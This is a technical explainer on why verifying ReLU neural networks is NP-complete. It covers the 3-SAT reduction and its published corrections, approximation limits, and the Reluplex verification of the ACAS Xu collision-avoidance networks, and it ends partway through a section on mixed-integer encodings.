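# Why verifying neural networks is NP-complete, and what that means for certifying learned models of interacting vehicles and robots

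## Learned models of interacting agents and what it means to verify one

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove statements about every output a neural network can produce, not just the outputs seen in tests. It grew out of program verification. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the basic method to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing, who broke a program into single instructions, proved a lemma about each, and combined the lemmas into a proof about the whole program. A neural network is also a fixed sequence of instructions, although training, rather than a programmer, sets its numbers.

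Engineers now use neural networks in vehicles and robots that move near one another, both to choose actions and to predict what the other machines will do. In one respect, proofs are easier here than in image recognition, because the property to be proved is easier to define. Positions are numbers, so "closer than two metres" is an inequality, whereas nobody can write down mathematically what counts as a picture of a cat.

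### Networks built from ReLUs

A feed-forward neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants, and applies a simple function σ to every result:

z_i = σ(W_i z_(i−1) + b_i)

Here z_0 is the network's input and the last z is its output. In a ReLU network, σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer often has no ReLU.

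Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to compute by hand. It has two inputs, three ReLUs and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2), h3 = ReLU(−x2), y = h1 + h2 − h3

For the input (4, −2), the three units produce 6, 0 and 2, so y = 6 + 0 − 2 = 4. For (3, 5), they produce 0, 5 and 0, so y = 5. The network always outputs the larger of its two inputs, because h2 − h3 always equals x2, and h1 adds x1 − x2 when x1 is larger and 0 otherwise.

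Every ReLU is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it outputs zero). Once the on/off pattern is fixed, only linear operations remain, so the network is piecewise linear. Three ReLUs have 2³ = 8 conceivable patterns, but only six occur in this network because h2 and h3 are never on together. A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ conceivable patterns, and much of the work of verification is finding out which ones occur.

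### Models of how agents move

A learned dynamics model is a network that predicts the next state of a system from its current state and the actions taken in it:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

For cars, x might hold each car's position and speed, and u each car's acceleration and steering angle. Engineers record or simulate many such transitions and adjust the weights to reduce the error. *Propagation Networks for Model-Based Control Under Partial Observation* (2018), for example, trains its model to minimise the distance between the predicted and actual next state of a set of interacting objects.

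When several agents interact, each one's motion depends on the others. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) models the change in an agent's state as a function of its own state, its own input, outside disturbances, and a coupling term for the other agents' influence. A network can include that coupling in more than one way.

The simplest way to model interacting agents is to stack their states into one long vector, the joint state, and train a single network on it. For two cars in a lane, each with a position and a speed, the joint state has four numbers. Such a network can learn any interaction, but its input has a fixed width, so a model of two cars cannot accept a third. Its structure also doesn't guarantee that it treats identical cars the same way, so swapping their labels may change the prediction.

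A sum of pairwise terms avoids both problems. Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*, used one small network, f_R, to compute the effect of one object on another, added up all the effects on each receiver, and gave the sum to another small network, f_O, together with the receiver's own state and any control input. Leaving out fixed attributes such as the stiffness of a spring, the scheme is

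e_ij = f_R(x_i, x_j)

x_j(t+1) = f_O(x_j, u_j, Σ_i e_ij)

The model applies the same f_R to every pair and the same f_O to every object, and a sum can take any number of terms in any order, so one trained model can handle groups of different sizes. Battaglia and colleagues trained theirs on scenes of six bodies under gravity and tested it on three, six and twelve. In practice, f_O predicted the next velocity, which they used to update the position. The computation grows mainly with the number of ordered pairs, n(n − 1). Their f_R had four hidden layers of 150 ReLUs and their f_O had one layer of 100, so a single time step takes 18,600 ReLU evaluations with six bodies and 80,400 with twelve.

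A graph neural network generalises this. Agents are nodes, an edge joins two agents that affect each other, and each node combines the messages that arrive along its edges. If every agent has an edge to every other, one round of messages is the pairwise sum. The graph can be much sparser when interactions are local. For a string of masses joined by springs, Battaglia and colleagues linked each mass only to its immediate neighbours and to the obstacle below. For robots, the usual criterion is distance. Garg and colleagues count agent j as a neighbour of agent i when the two are within a sensing radius R of each other. Designers can also run several rounds of messages, so that agents affect others beyond their immediate neighbours. Because edges appear and vanish as the agents move, a graph network made of ReLU parts amounts to a different ReLU network for each arrangement of neighbours.

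### Dynamics models, policies and predictors

A learned policy is a network π that chooses actions, u(t) = π(x(t)), whereas a learned model of the world predicts how the world responds to them. People often call any network inside a robot "the model", which causes confusion about what a proof covers. The two kinds of network have different properties to verify. Albarghouthi suggests restricting a robot controller's actions, so that it never outputs "right" when there is an obstacle to the right. For a network that models a swinging pendulum, he suggests restricting the predictions, so that the predicted next state never has more energy than the current one.

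A trajectory predictor takes the recent tracks of nearby road users, often with a map, and outputs the paths they are likely to follow over the next few seconds. It often gives several alternative paths, with a probability for each. Unlike a dynamics model, it usually has no input for the action one's own car is about to take, so it can estimate where a cyclist will probably go but not how the cyclist's path would change if the car braked. Predictors that do accept the car's planned path are closer to dynamics models.

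Putting a policy together with a dynamics model gives a closed loop, in which the controller's output changes the state that it reads next:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

Safety from collisions is a property of this loop. A robot that never turns right into an obstacle can still collide with another robot that drives into it from the right, and no proof about π alone can rule that out. One can analyze the loop using reachable sets. Let R_0 be the set of allowed starting states, and let R_(t+1) contain f(x, π(x)) for every x in R_t. Then R_t contains every state the system can be in after t steps, and the system is safe for T steps if none of R_0, …, R_T contains a collision. Garg and colleagues define safety more strictly, requiring the joint state to stay in the safe set at all times rather than for T steps. If f is itself a learned network, the proof applies to real machines only as far as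 f matches them.

### The verification query

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the basic problem as an implication: if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. It is often handier to turn this round. Let B, the forbidden region, be everything outside Y. The verification query is then:

Is there an x in X such that f(x) is in B?

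An input that makes the answer yes is a counterexample. If the answer is no, the network is verified as safe only for this X and this B.

A learned model might use the current gap g between two cars in one lane, their speeds, and the rear car's acceleration a to predict the gap one second later. Let X contain all states with 20 ≤ g ≤ 60 metres, both speeds between 20 and 30 metres per second, and a between −8 and 2 metres per second squared. Let B contain every predicted gap of 5 metres or less. If the front car holds its speed, the smallest gap possible under ordinary kinematics is 9 metres, because the rear car starts 20 metres behind and covers 31 metres while the front car covers 20. The network's weights are fitted to data, however, so it may agree with the kinematic formula almost everywhere and still output 4 metres in a part of X with little training data. Verification checks whether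 X contains any state for which the network's output falls in B. To check the rear car's policy as well, one replaces the free input a with the policy's output.

Linear inequalities describe both regions in this example, which suits most verifiers. Liu and colleagues assume that X is a polytope (a region bounded by flat faces) and that Y is a polytope or the complement of one. In two or three dimensions, the natural condition is that the straight-line distance between any two agents exceeds a safe distance. The boundary of that condition is curved, so one has to approximate it with flat pieces or use another method. Choosing the regions also takes judgement, such as deciding whether 5 metres is the right limit and whether X should include a front car that brakes hard. Albarghouthi is among those who think specification is harder than verification.

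### Why test samples do not settle it

Testing the network on many inputs from X can settle the query only by finding a bad output, which is a counterexample. Even a million good outputs would not settle it, because X contains infinitely many points and the tests don't guarantee good outputs at the untested points.

Bollig gives another network with the same structure as the maximum network above but different weights. It closely approximates the maximum on three samples with positive inputs, outputting 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). At (−5, −5), however, none of its ReLUs is active, and it outputs 0.07 instead of −5.

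Sampling more evenly helps less than one might hope, because a ReLU network can contain very narrow spikes. The function

s(x) = [ReLU(x − c + ε) − 2 ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − ε)] / ε

equals 1 at x = c and 0 everywhere further than ε from c. If x ranges from 0 to 1 and ε is one millionth, a thousand random samples will miss a spike in the interior with a probability of about 99.8%. Training is unlikely to produce exactly this function, but a proof has to exclude it.

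If we can prove a bound on how much the output changes per unit of change in the input (a Lipschitz constant), then good results on a fine enough grid of samples guarantee good results between the grid points. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 100 values per input, the two-car model's four inputs need 10⁸ runs. Six cars, each with a position, a speed and an acceleration, have 18 inputs and need 10³⁶ runs.

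Good test results also do not necessarily carry over to a changed set-up. Garg and colleagues describe learned navigation policies with a reported safety rate of 100% for small groups. They also note that one such method had safety violations above 3% when its designers tested it with eight agents.

### Sound, complete and incomplete methods

A verifier is sound if it never reports an unsafe network as safe. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, always determines whether the network is safe. An incomplete verifier is also sound, but it may return "unknown", usually because it sacrifices precision for speed.

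The maximum network shows how this happens. Let both inputs range from 0 to 1, and let the forbidden region be y ≥ 1.5. The output cannot reach this region, since the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 1. A fast incomplete method computes a range for each unit separately. It computes that h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1 and that h3 is 0, so y lies between 0 and 2. That range overlaps the forbidden region, so the method has to return "unknown". The range is too wide because the method treats h1 and h2 as independent, although h1 reaches 1 only when x2 is 0 and h2 reaches 1 only when x2 is 1.

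A complete verifier can recover the definite answer by splitting the problem into cases. Over this input region h1 is an unstable neuron, on for some inputs and off for others. When h1 is on, y = x1, and when it is off, y = x2. Neither exceeds 1, so the answer is a definite no. With k unstable neurons there can be up to 2ᵏ cases, so much of the work in complete methods goes into avoiding most of the splits. *Reluplex* (2017) presented an early solver of this kind and tested it on the networks of a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

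Albarghouthi also uses "sound" and "complete" in a slightly different sense, to describe the translation of a network into logical formulas. A translation is sound if the formula misses none of the network's behaviour, and complete if it adds none. He notes that most of these translations treat the network's arithmetic as exact, whereas real computers round. The program that runs on the vehicle can therefore differ slightly from the network that a sound proof covers.

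### How hard the query is

P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps for an input of size n. NP is the class in which every yes answer has short evidence that is quick to check, and coNP is the class in which every no answer has such evidence. The verification query is in NP because a yes answer means the network is unsafe, and running the network once on a counterexample confirms that.

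A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. Undecidable problems are harder still, because no algorithm answers every instance correctly, however long it runs. The standard example is deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop.

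Bollig shows that if a network has only linear layers and no ReLUs, the query reduces to linear programming (finding a point that satisfies a list of linear inequalities), which is in P. With ReLUs, the query is NP-complete, by a reduction from the logic problem 3-SAT. Engineers usually want to know whether the network is safe for all inputs in X. That question is the complement of the query, so it is coNP-complete. Every unsafe network has a short proof that it is unsafe, but no one knows of a kind of short, quickly checkable proof of safety that every safe network has.

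The two textbooks disagree about whether verification is decidable for networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. Albarghouthi says that adding functions like exp, cos and log to the arithmetic makes the problem undecidable. Bollig, writing later, treats the exponential separately and says its status is unknown, because deciding a general logic for queries about these networks is equivalent to Alfred Tarski's problem about real arithmetic with exponentials, which remains open. For ReLU networks, every query in that logic is decidable.

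NP-completeness also concerns the worst case, so a particular network and input region need not be hard to check. Albarghouthi remarks that solvers for this kind of arithmetic handle large formulas despite the problem's NP-completeness.

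## The proof that verification is NP-complete

A proof of NP-completeness has two halves. One shows that the problem is in NP, and the other shows that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Guy Katz and colleagues published both halves for ReLU networks in an appendix to *Reluplex* (2017). In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange pointed out a mistake in each half and repaired both, though they saw no reason to doubt the theorem itself. They call the verification query "reachability" because the question is whether some input in X can reach the region B. Bollig teaches the repaired hardness proof, which is short enough to check by hand.

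### From a logic formula to a network

The hardness half starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. Each variable in the formula is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins three literals with "or", and the formula joins its clauses with "and". Sälzer and Lange use an example with four variables and three clauses:

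(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3)

Setting X0, X1 and X3 to true and X2 to false makes all three clauses true, so the formula is satisfiable. Four variables have only 16 possible assignments, and 10 of them satisfy this formula. But n variables have 2ⁿ assignments, and 3-SAT is NP-complete.

A reduction from 3-SAT to verification is a quick translation of any formula into a verification query with the same answer. Such a reduction is enough to make verification NP-hard, because anyone with a fast verifier could then solve 3-SAT quickly by translating the formula and running the verifier on the resulting query.

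Katz and colleagues gave the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and assembled the rest from small pieces that they called gadgets:

not(x) = 1 − x

or(a, b, c) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

and(y1, …, ym) = y1 + … + ym

The not gadget swaps 0 and 1. In the or gadget, the ReLU receives 1 if all three literals are false, so the output is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one literal is true, the ReLU receives zero or a negative number, and the output is 1. Without the ReLU, the gadget would output the number of true literals, and a clause with three true literals could offset two false clauses in the total. The and gadget adds the clause outputs. With m clauses, the total is m only if every clause outputs 1.

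The verification query is then whether the output y can equal m, which is 3 in the example. A satisfying assignment serves as the counterexample. The table shows what the network computes for an assignment that satisfies the formula and for one that doesn't. Each cell gives the values of the three literals, followed by the output of the or gadget.

| Clause | Input (1, 1, 0, 1) | Input (1, 0, 1, 0) |
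|---|---|---|
| X0 or X1 or X2 | 1, 1, 0 → 1 | 1, 0, 1 → 1 |
| not X0 or X1 or not X2 | 0, 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0, 0 → 0 |
| not X1 or X2 or X3 | 0, 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 1, 0 → 1 |
| Output y | 3 | 2 |

### Forcing the inputs to be 0 or 1

The table covers only inputs that are 0 or 1, but a ReLU network accepts any real number. The input region X cannot restrict inputs to these two values, because a region defined by linear inequalities that contains both 0 and 1 also contains everything between them.

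Without the restriction the translation fails completely. Set every input to 1/2. Every literal then equals 1/2, whether or not it has a "not" in front, so the literals of each clause add up to 3/2 and each or gadget outputs 1. The total is m, and the input passes as a solution to any formula at all. The simplest formula that nothing satisfies is "x and not x", which one can write with three literals per clause as

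(X or X or X) and (not X or not X or not X)

Here every input between 1/3 and 2/3 gives y = 2, the value that is supposed to signal a satisfying assignment.

Katz and colleagues saw that they had to exclude such inputs. They limited each input to the range from 0 to 1 and attached a further gadget to it, using a very small number ε:

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

They required the gadget's output to lie between 0 and ε, and claimed that this happens only if x is within ε of 0 or of 1. Sälzer and Lange showed that the claim is false. At x = 2ε, for example, both ReLUs are off and the output is 0, which is allowed. Every x from 0 to 1 gives an allowed output, so the gadget excludes none of these values. An input with every value set to 1/2 therefore passes, and the published translation turns every formula into a query whose answer is yes.

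Sälzer and Lange replaced the gadget with

bool(x) = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

The two ReLUs together compute the distance from x to 1/2, and the gadget subtracts 1/2 from it, so the output is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 1/2, for example, the output is −1/2. Each input gets its own bool gadget, and the forbidden region becomes "y = m and every bool output is 0". The solutions to the query are then exactly the true/false assignments that satisfy the formula. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m ReLUs, so the translation takes polynomial time, and the verification query is NP-hard.

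Katz and colleagues also corrected this half of their proof, using a different fix, in a 2021 extended version of their paper. Sälzer and Lange found a related mistake in a 2018 proof by Ruan and colleagues, which used the sign of a number as its truth value. Adding the same number to two numbers with the same sign can give results with different signs. For example, −3 and −1 are both negative, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1.

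These networks mix ReLUs with hidden units that pass on a plain sum, but the query remains NP-hard when every hidden unit is a ReLU. Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed this in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, an expanded version of their earlier paper. Any number t equals ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), so two ReLUs can replace each plain unit.

### One hidden layer and one output

Sälzer and Lange also compressed the construction into a network with a single hidden layer and a single output. Writing a_j, b_j and c_j for the values of the three literals in clause j, the output is

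y = Σ_i [ReLU(1/2 − x_i) + ReLU(x_i − 1/2)] − Σ_j ReLU(1 − a_j − b_j − c_j)

The input region is the box in which every x_i lies between 0 and 1, and the forbidden output is y = n/2. Each term of the first sum is the distance from one input to 1/2, so this sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is a penalty that is never negative and equals the number of false clauses when every input is 0 or 1. The output can therefore reach n/2 only at a satisfying assignment. The example formula needs 11 ReLUs and a target of 2. The satisfying input from the table gives 2 − 0 = 2, and the failing one gives 2 − 1 = 1.

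For "x and not x", the output simplifies to

y = |x − 1/2| − ReLU(1 − 3x) − ReLU(3x − 2)

At x = 0 and x = 1, y = 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, because one of the two clauses is false. At x = 1/2 both clauses pass, but the distance term is 0, so y = 0. The largest value of y is 1/6, at x = 1/3 and x = 2/3. This is below the target of 1/2, so the answer to the query is no, as it should be.

This version matters for vehicles because its queries have the same form as practical safety checks. The output never exceeds n/2 inside the box, so one can replace "y = n/2" with "y ≥ n/2". The query then specifies only a range for each input and a threshold on one output, as does a check of whether the predicted gap between two cars can fall to 5 metres or less.

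The problem also stays hard when small numerical errors are allowed. If a formula is unsatisfiable, the output stays at least 1/3 below the target everywhere in the box. Rounding each x_i of any input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives an assignment that makes some clause false. If d is the sum of the rounding distances of that clause's three literals, the clause subtracts at least 1 − d from the output, and the distance terms fall short of n/2 by at least d/3 (the worst case is a single variable that fills all three places). The total shortfall is smallest at d = 1, where it is 1/3. A method that could always estimate the network's highest output with an error below 1/6 would therefore solve 3-SAT.

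### Hardness with simpler units and weights

Another way to simplify a network is to limit the number of inputs to each ReLU. Sälzer and Lange proved that the query stays NP-hard even if every ReLU has only one input with a non-zero weight. They dropped the "or" and "and" gadgets, let the network output the sum of the literals in each clause, and moved the condition that each sum be at least 1 into the forbidden region. The only ReLUs left are in the "bool" gadgets, where they force the inputs to be whole numbers. The rest of the query is linear, but the whole-number requirement is enough to make it NP-hard, as it is for mixed-integer linear programs. This construction also uses linear units. For networks made only of ReLUs, they proved hardness with at most two inputs with non-zero weights per unit.

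The constructions so far use the weights and constants −1, 0, 1/2 and 1, a combination that training is unlikely to produce. Sälzer and Lange therefore proved a separate result about weights. Choose any two positive fractions c and d. The query is NP-hard even for networks whose weights and constants all come from the three values −c, 0 and d. The idea is to let other numbers stand for true and false, namely 1/c and −d/c². If c and d are both 1, true is 1 and false is −1, and the gadget that enforces this computes

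1 − ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) = 1 − |x|

which is 0 only at those two values. Rounding every weight to −1, 0 or 1 therefore does not make verification easy in general. The networks in this proof have eight layers, so it does not establish hardness for networks that have both a single hidden layer and only three weight values. Two values, −c and c, are enough if the inequalities that define the regions may combine several variables.

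### Short evidence that a network is unsafe

For the other half of the theorem, membership in NP, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the evidence for a yes answer. Running the network on the counterexample checks it quickly, but they did not show that it is short. Real numbers can have infinitely many digits, and their argument did not rule out a network whose only counterexamples contain numbers too long to write down in polynomial time.

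Sälzer and Lange guess the state of each ReLU instead, which takes one bit per ReLU. Suppose a ReLU has the input z and the output h. If the guess is "on", they replace the ReLU with the conditions

z ≥ 0 and h = z

and if the guess is "off", with

z ≤ 0 and h = 0

After these replacements, only linear equations and inequalities remain, including those that define X and B, so linear programming can find a solution in polynomial time if one exists. Any solution contains an input that makes the network produce a forbidden output. Conversely, any counterexample switches each ReLU either on or off, and the linear program for that pattern has a solution. The pattern is therefore valid evidence that a counterexample exists, and its length is the number of ReLUs.

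The network from Bollig that outputs the larger of its two inputs is an example. Let both inputs range from 0 to 1, and let the forbidden region be y ≥ 0.9. Suppose we guess that h1 and h2 are on and h3 is off. The conditions are then x1 ≥ x2, x2 ≥ 0, and y = (x1 − x2) + x2 = x1 ≥ 0.9. The input (0.95, 0.5) satisfies them all, so three bits are enough to prove that the network can produce a forbidden output.

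The same argument fills the gap that Katz and colleagues left. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose number of digits is polynomial in the size of the program. Sälzer and Lange concluded that whenever the answer to a query is yes, there is a counterexample of polynomial length. Running the network on such a counterexample is therefore a valid check.

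The proof also extends to other networks and specifications. If an activation function consists of several linear pieces, the guess includes which piece applies at each neuron. If the forbidden region contains an "or", the guess also includes which alternative holds. A collision in a group of vehicles has this form, since it means that cars 1 and 2 are too close, or cars 1 and 3, and so on through all the pairs. The guess then includes one pair, and the problem stays in NP as long as linear inequalities describe "too close". One can also prove membership in NP by translating the query into a mixed-integer linear program. This requires a bound on the input of every ReLU, which one can guarantee in general only if X bounds each of the network's inputs.

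### Why a safety proof may be long

Proving a network safe requires ruling out every on/off pattern, whereas one pattern is enough to show that it is unsafe. Ruling out a single pattern is easy, because if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, we can always multiply some of them by suitable numbers and add them to get a contradiction. For example, if the forbidden region in the network above is y ≥ 1.5, the same pattern requires x1 ≥ 1.5 while X requires x1 ≤ 1, and together these give 0 ≥ 0.5. But a proof that handles the patterns one at a time could be far larger than the network.

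A better proof may rule out many patterns at once, and many safe networks have short proofs. But if every safe network had a short proof that could be checked quickly, NP would equal coNP. The reduction turns every unsatisfiable formula into a network that never produces the forbidden output, so a short proof that the network is safe would also be a short proof that no assignment satisfies the formula. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, although nobody has proved it.

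The burden of evidence in certification is therefore uneven. Someone who finds an input for which a learned model predicts a dangerous gap only has to submit that input, and anyone can check it by running the model. A manufacturer who claims that no such input exists may have to supply a very large proof, or ask the regulator to trust or repeat a long computation.

Some safety requirements, such as "for every state there is an action that prevents a collision", do not fit this scheme because they combine "for every" with "there is". Sälzer and Lange left open whether queries that alternate in this way are complete for the classes above NP and coNP in the polynomial hierarchy.

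### When the query is easy

An algorithm can also try every pattern, which takes at most 1,024 linear programs for a network with 10 ReLUs. If the number of ReLUs is limited to a fixed k, the number of linear programs is at most the constant 2ᵏ, and the total time is polynomial in the size of everything else, such as the number of inputs and the length of the weights. Sälzer and Lange concluded that the number of ReLUs makes the problem hard. Trying every pattern is practical only when k is small. The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied have 300 ReLUs each, so they could require up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, linear programs.

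Only the states of the unstable neurons have to be guessed. Which neurons are unstable depends on the weights and on X, so the same network may be easy to check on a small region and hard to check on a large one. In the networks that the reduction produces, both ReLUs in every bool gadget switch at 1/2, the middle of the input's range, so both are unstable. There is no reason to expect training to produce this arrangement. The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict how long a particular trained network will take to verify. *Reluplex* includes experiments in which the solver could ignore many of the ReLUs.

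The reduction also needs one input for every variable in the formula, so its hard instances have many inputs. With few inputs and a single hidden layer, there is a much better bound than 2ᵏ. Each ReLU switches along one flat surface in the space of inputs, and k such surfaces cut a space with d dimensions into at most

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

regions, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of k. A model of two cars with four inputs and a hidden layer of 100 ReLUs has at most about 4.1 million regions, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ conceivable patterns. A computer can work through 4.1 million small linear programs. Adding more cars to the joint state raises d, and with it the bound. Additional hidden layers can also produce many more regions than this formula allows, so it does not cover a deep network, or a small model that one applies many times in a row.

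### Approximate answers

Computing exact answers can take a long time. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, for a related problem, there is also a limit on how accurate a fast method can be guaranteed to be. The problem is to find the minimum adversarial distortion, r0, which is the size of the smallest change to a given input that makes the network give a wrong answer. A verifier that cannot find r0 exactly may still prove that no change smaller than some radius r causes a wrong answer. The ratio r0/r measures the quality of this certificate. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and a ratio of 10 means that the network tolerates changes ten times larger than the certificate covers.

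The paper proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for every network with n neurons. The o(1) term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so this ratio is close to the natural logarithm of the number of neurons, which is about 9.2 for 10,000 neurons. If the asymptotic formula applied exactly at that size, no polynomial-time algorithm could guarantee to certify at least a ninth of the true radius for every network.

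A second result in the paper depends on the exponential time hypothesis, the unproven assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. If it holds, even algorithms somewhat slower than polynomial cannot guarantee the same ratio, because any algorithm that does must have a running time that grows at least about as fast as 2 to the power nᶜ, for some fixed c between 0 and 1.

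Both results apply to the ℓ1 norm, which measures a change by adding up the absolute changes in all the inputs. For a model of several cars, an ℓ1 limit would bound the total sensor error across all the cars, whereas an engineer would more often limit each sensor's error separately. The results also concern a guarantee for all networks, so a fast method may still produce a radius close to r0 for a particular network.

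An incomplete method can run in polynomial time without contradicting these theorems, because it may return "unknown". If P ≠ NP, every such method must fail to certify some safe networks. This matters less to an engineer than to a theorist, because the engineer needs a proof for only one network and has some choice over which one. If the verifier returns "unknown", the engineer can split X into smaller regions, give the verifier more time, or train a network that is easier to verify.

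## Two aircraft: verifying the ACAS Xu networks

Besides the NP-completeness theorem, *Reluplex* presents an algorithm of the same name and reports what the algorithm proved about real networks. The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Large commercial aircraft must carry an older system, TCAS, developed after several midair collisions. A newer design, ACAS X, chooses its alerts by solving an optimisation problem that weighs the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. ACAS Xu, its unmanned variant, advises only horizontal turns. Each encounter involves the ownship, which carries the system, and one intruder.

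### Forty-five networks in place of a table

The system's developers first used a lookup table that mapped sensor measurements to advisories. The table took up more than 2 GB, which worried them because certified aircraft computers have little memory. They trained a neural network to replace it, and later swapped that network for 45 smaller ones that together need less than 3 MB.

Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, and the two aircraft's speeds. The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advisory, which has five possibilities, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Its five outputs are scores for the five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left,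 weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

These networks are a learned policy, not a dynamics model, so a proof about them covers only the advice they give.

Earlier certification work on ACAS X had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues wanted a proof, so they wrote Reluplex to search the whole range of inputs.

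### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and allows some values to violate their bounds temporarily. It repairs the violations one at a time until none is left or it can show that no repair is possible. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, b for its input and f for its output, and also allows them to violate the condition f = ReLU(b) temporarily. Linear equations connect b to the previous layer and f to the next one.

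Katz and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with one input and two ReLUs:

b1 = x, b2 = −x, y = f1 + f2

This network returns non-negative inputs unchanged. The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1.

1. Every variable starts at 0. This violates y ≥ 0.5, so Reluplex raises y to 0.5, and raises f1 to 0.5 so that y = f1 + f2 still holds.
2. Now f1 is 0.5 but b1 is 0, which violates the first ReLU. Reluplex raises b1 to 0.5.
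3. The equation b1 = x no longer holds, so Reluplex raises x to 0.5.
4. The equation b2 = −x no longer holds, so Reluplex lowers b2 to −0.5. The second ReLU then requires f2 = 0, which is already its value.

All the conditions now hold, and x = 0.5 is the answer. Reluplex never had to guess whether a ReLU was on or off.

On larger networks, the repairs can repeat in a cycle. Once Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times (a number its designers found by experiment), it splits the problem into one branch with b ≥ 0, where the ReLU is on, and another with b ≤ 0, where it is off. The search eventually ends because a branch in which every ReLU is fixed on or off is an ordinary linear program. With exact arithmetic, Reluplex is therefore a complete verifier.

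Splitting also narrows the ranges of other variables. If Reluplex derives that another ReLU's input is always positive in the current branch, that ReLU is on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed all the rest. Sometimes the derived limits contradict each other, for example when a variable's lower limit exceeds its upper limit. The current branch then has no solution, and Reluplex goes back to the split that caused the contradiction. If that was the fifth of eight nested splits, it can discard the last three immediately.

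### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers, which are general programs for solving logical formulas with arithmetic, and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs. They posed eight simple queries about two of the networks and allowed four hours for each. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds. Gurobi answered three in about a second each and ran out of time on the other five. Judging by its logs, it was fast until it had to split cases. The SMT solvers Yices and MathSAT answered two queries each, and CVC4 and Z3 answered none. All eight queries could be satisfied by some input, so the comparison tested how well the solvers find such inputs, not how well they prove safety.

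The main experiment did test proofs. It covered ten properties, some for nearly all the networks and some for only one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Holds for 41, timeout on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 hours |
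| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower than the ownship: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
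| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Fails | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Holds | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 5.5 hours |

The 166 queries that did not time out took about ten days of computing in total. The maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks for each property, ranged from 21 to 69, far below the 300 needed to split on every ReLU.

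The two failures had different causes. The networks are biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The developers judged this behaviour acceptable, so the fault was in property 2, not in the networks. The counterexample to property 8 showed a real discrepancy between a network and the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

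Running time depended heavily on the size of the input region. In a separate test, Katz and colleagues picked individual input points and checked whether the advisory could change if each input value moved by up to δ. For one of these points, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and about four hours with δ = 0.1. Reluplex could not resolve property 7, whose input region includes every direction and heading, and distances from 0 to 60,760 feet.

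### Encoding a ReLU with a whole-number variable

A mixed-integer linear program can represent a ReLU exactly. Suppose h = ReLU(z), and we already know that z lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. We add a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and require

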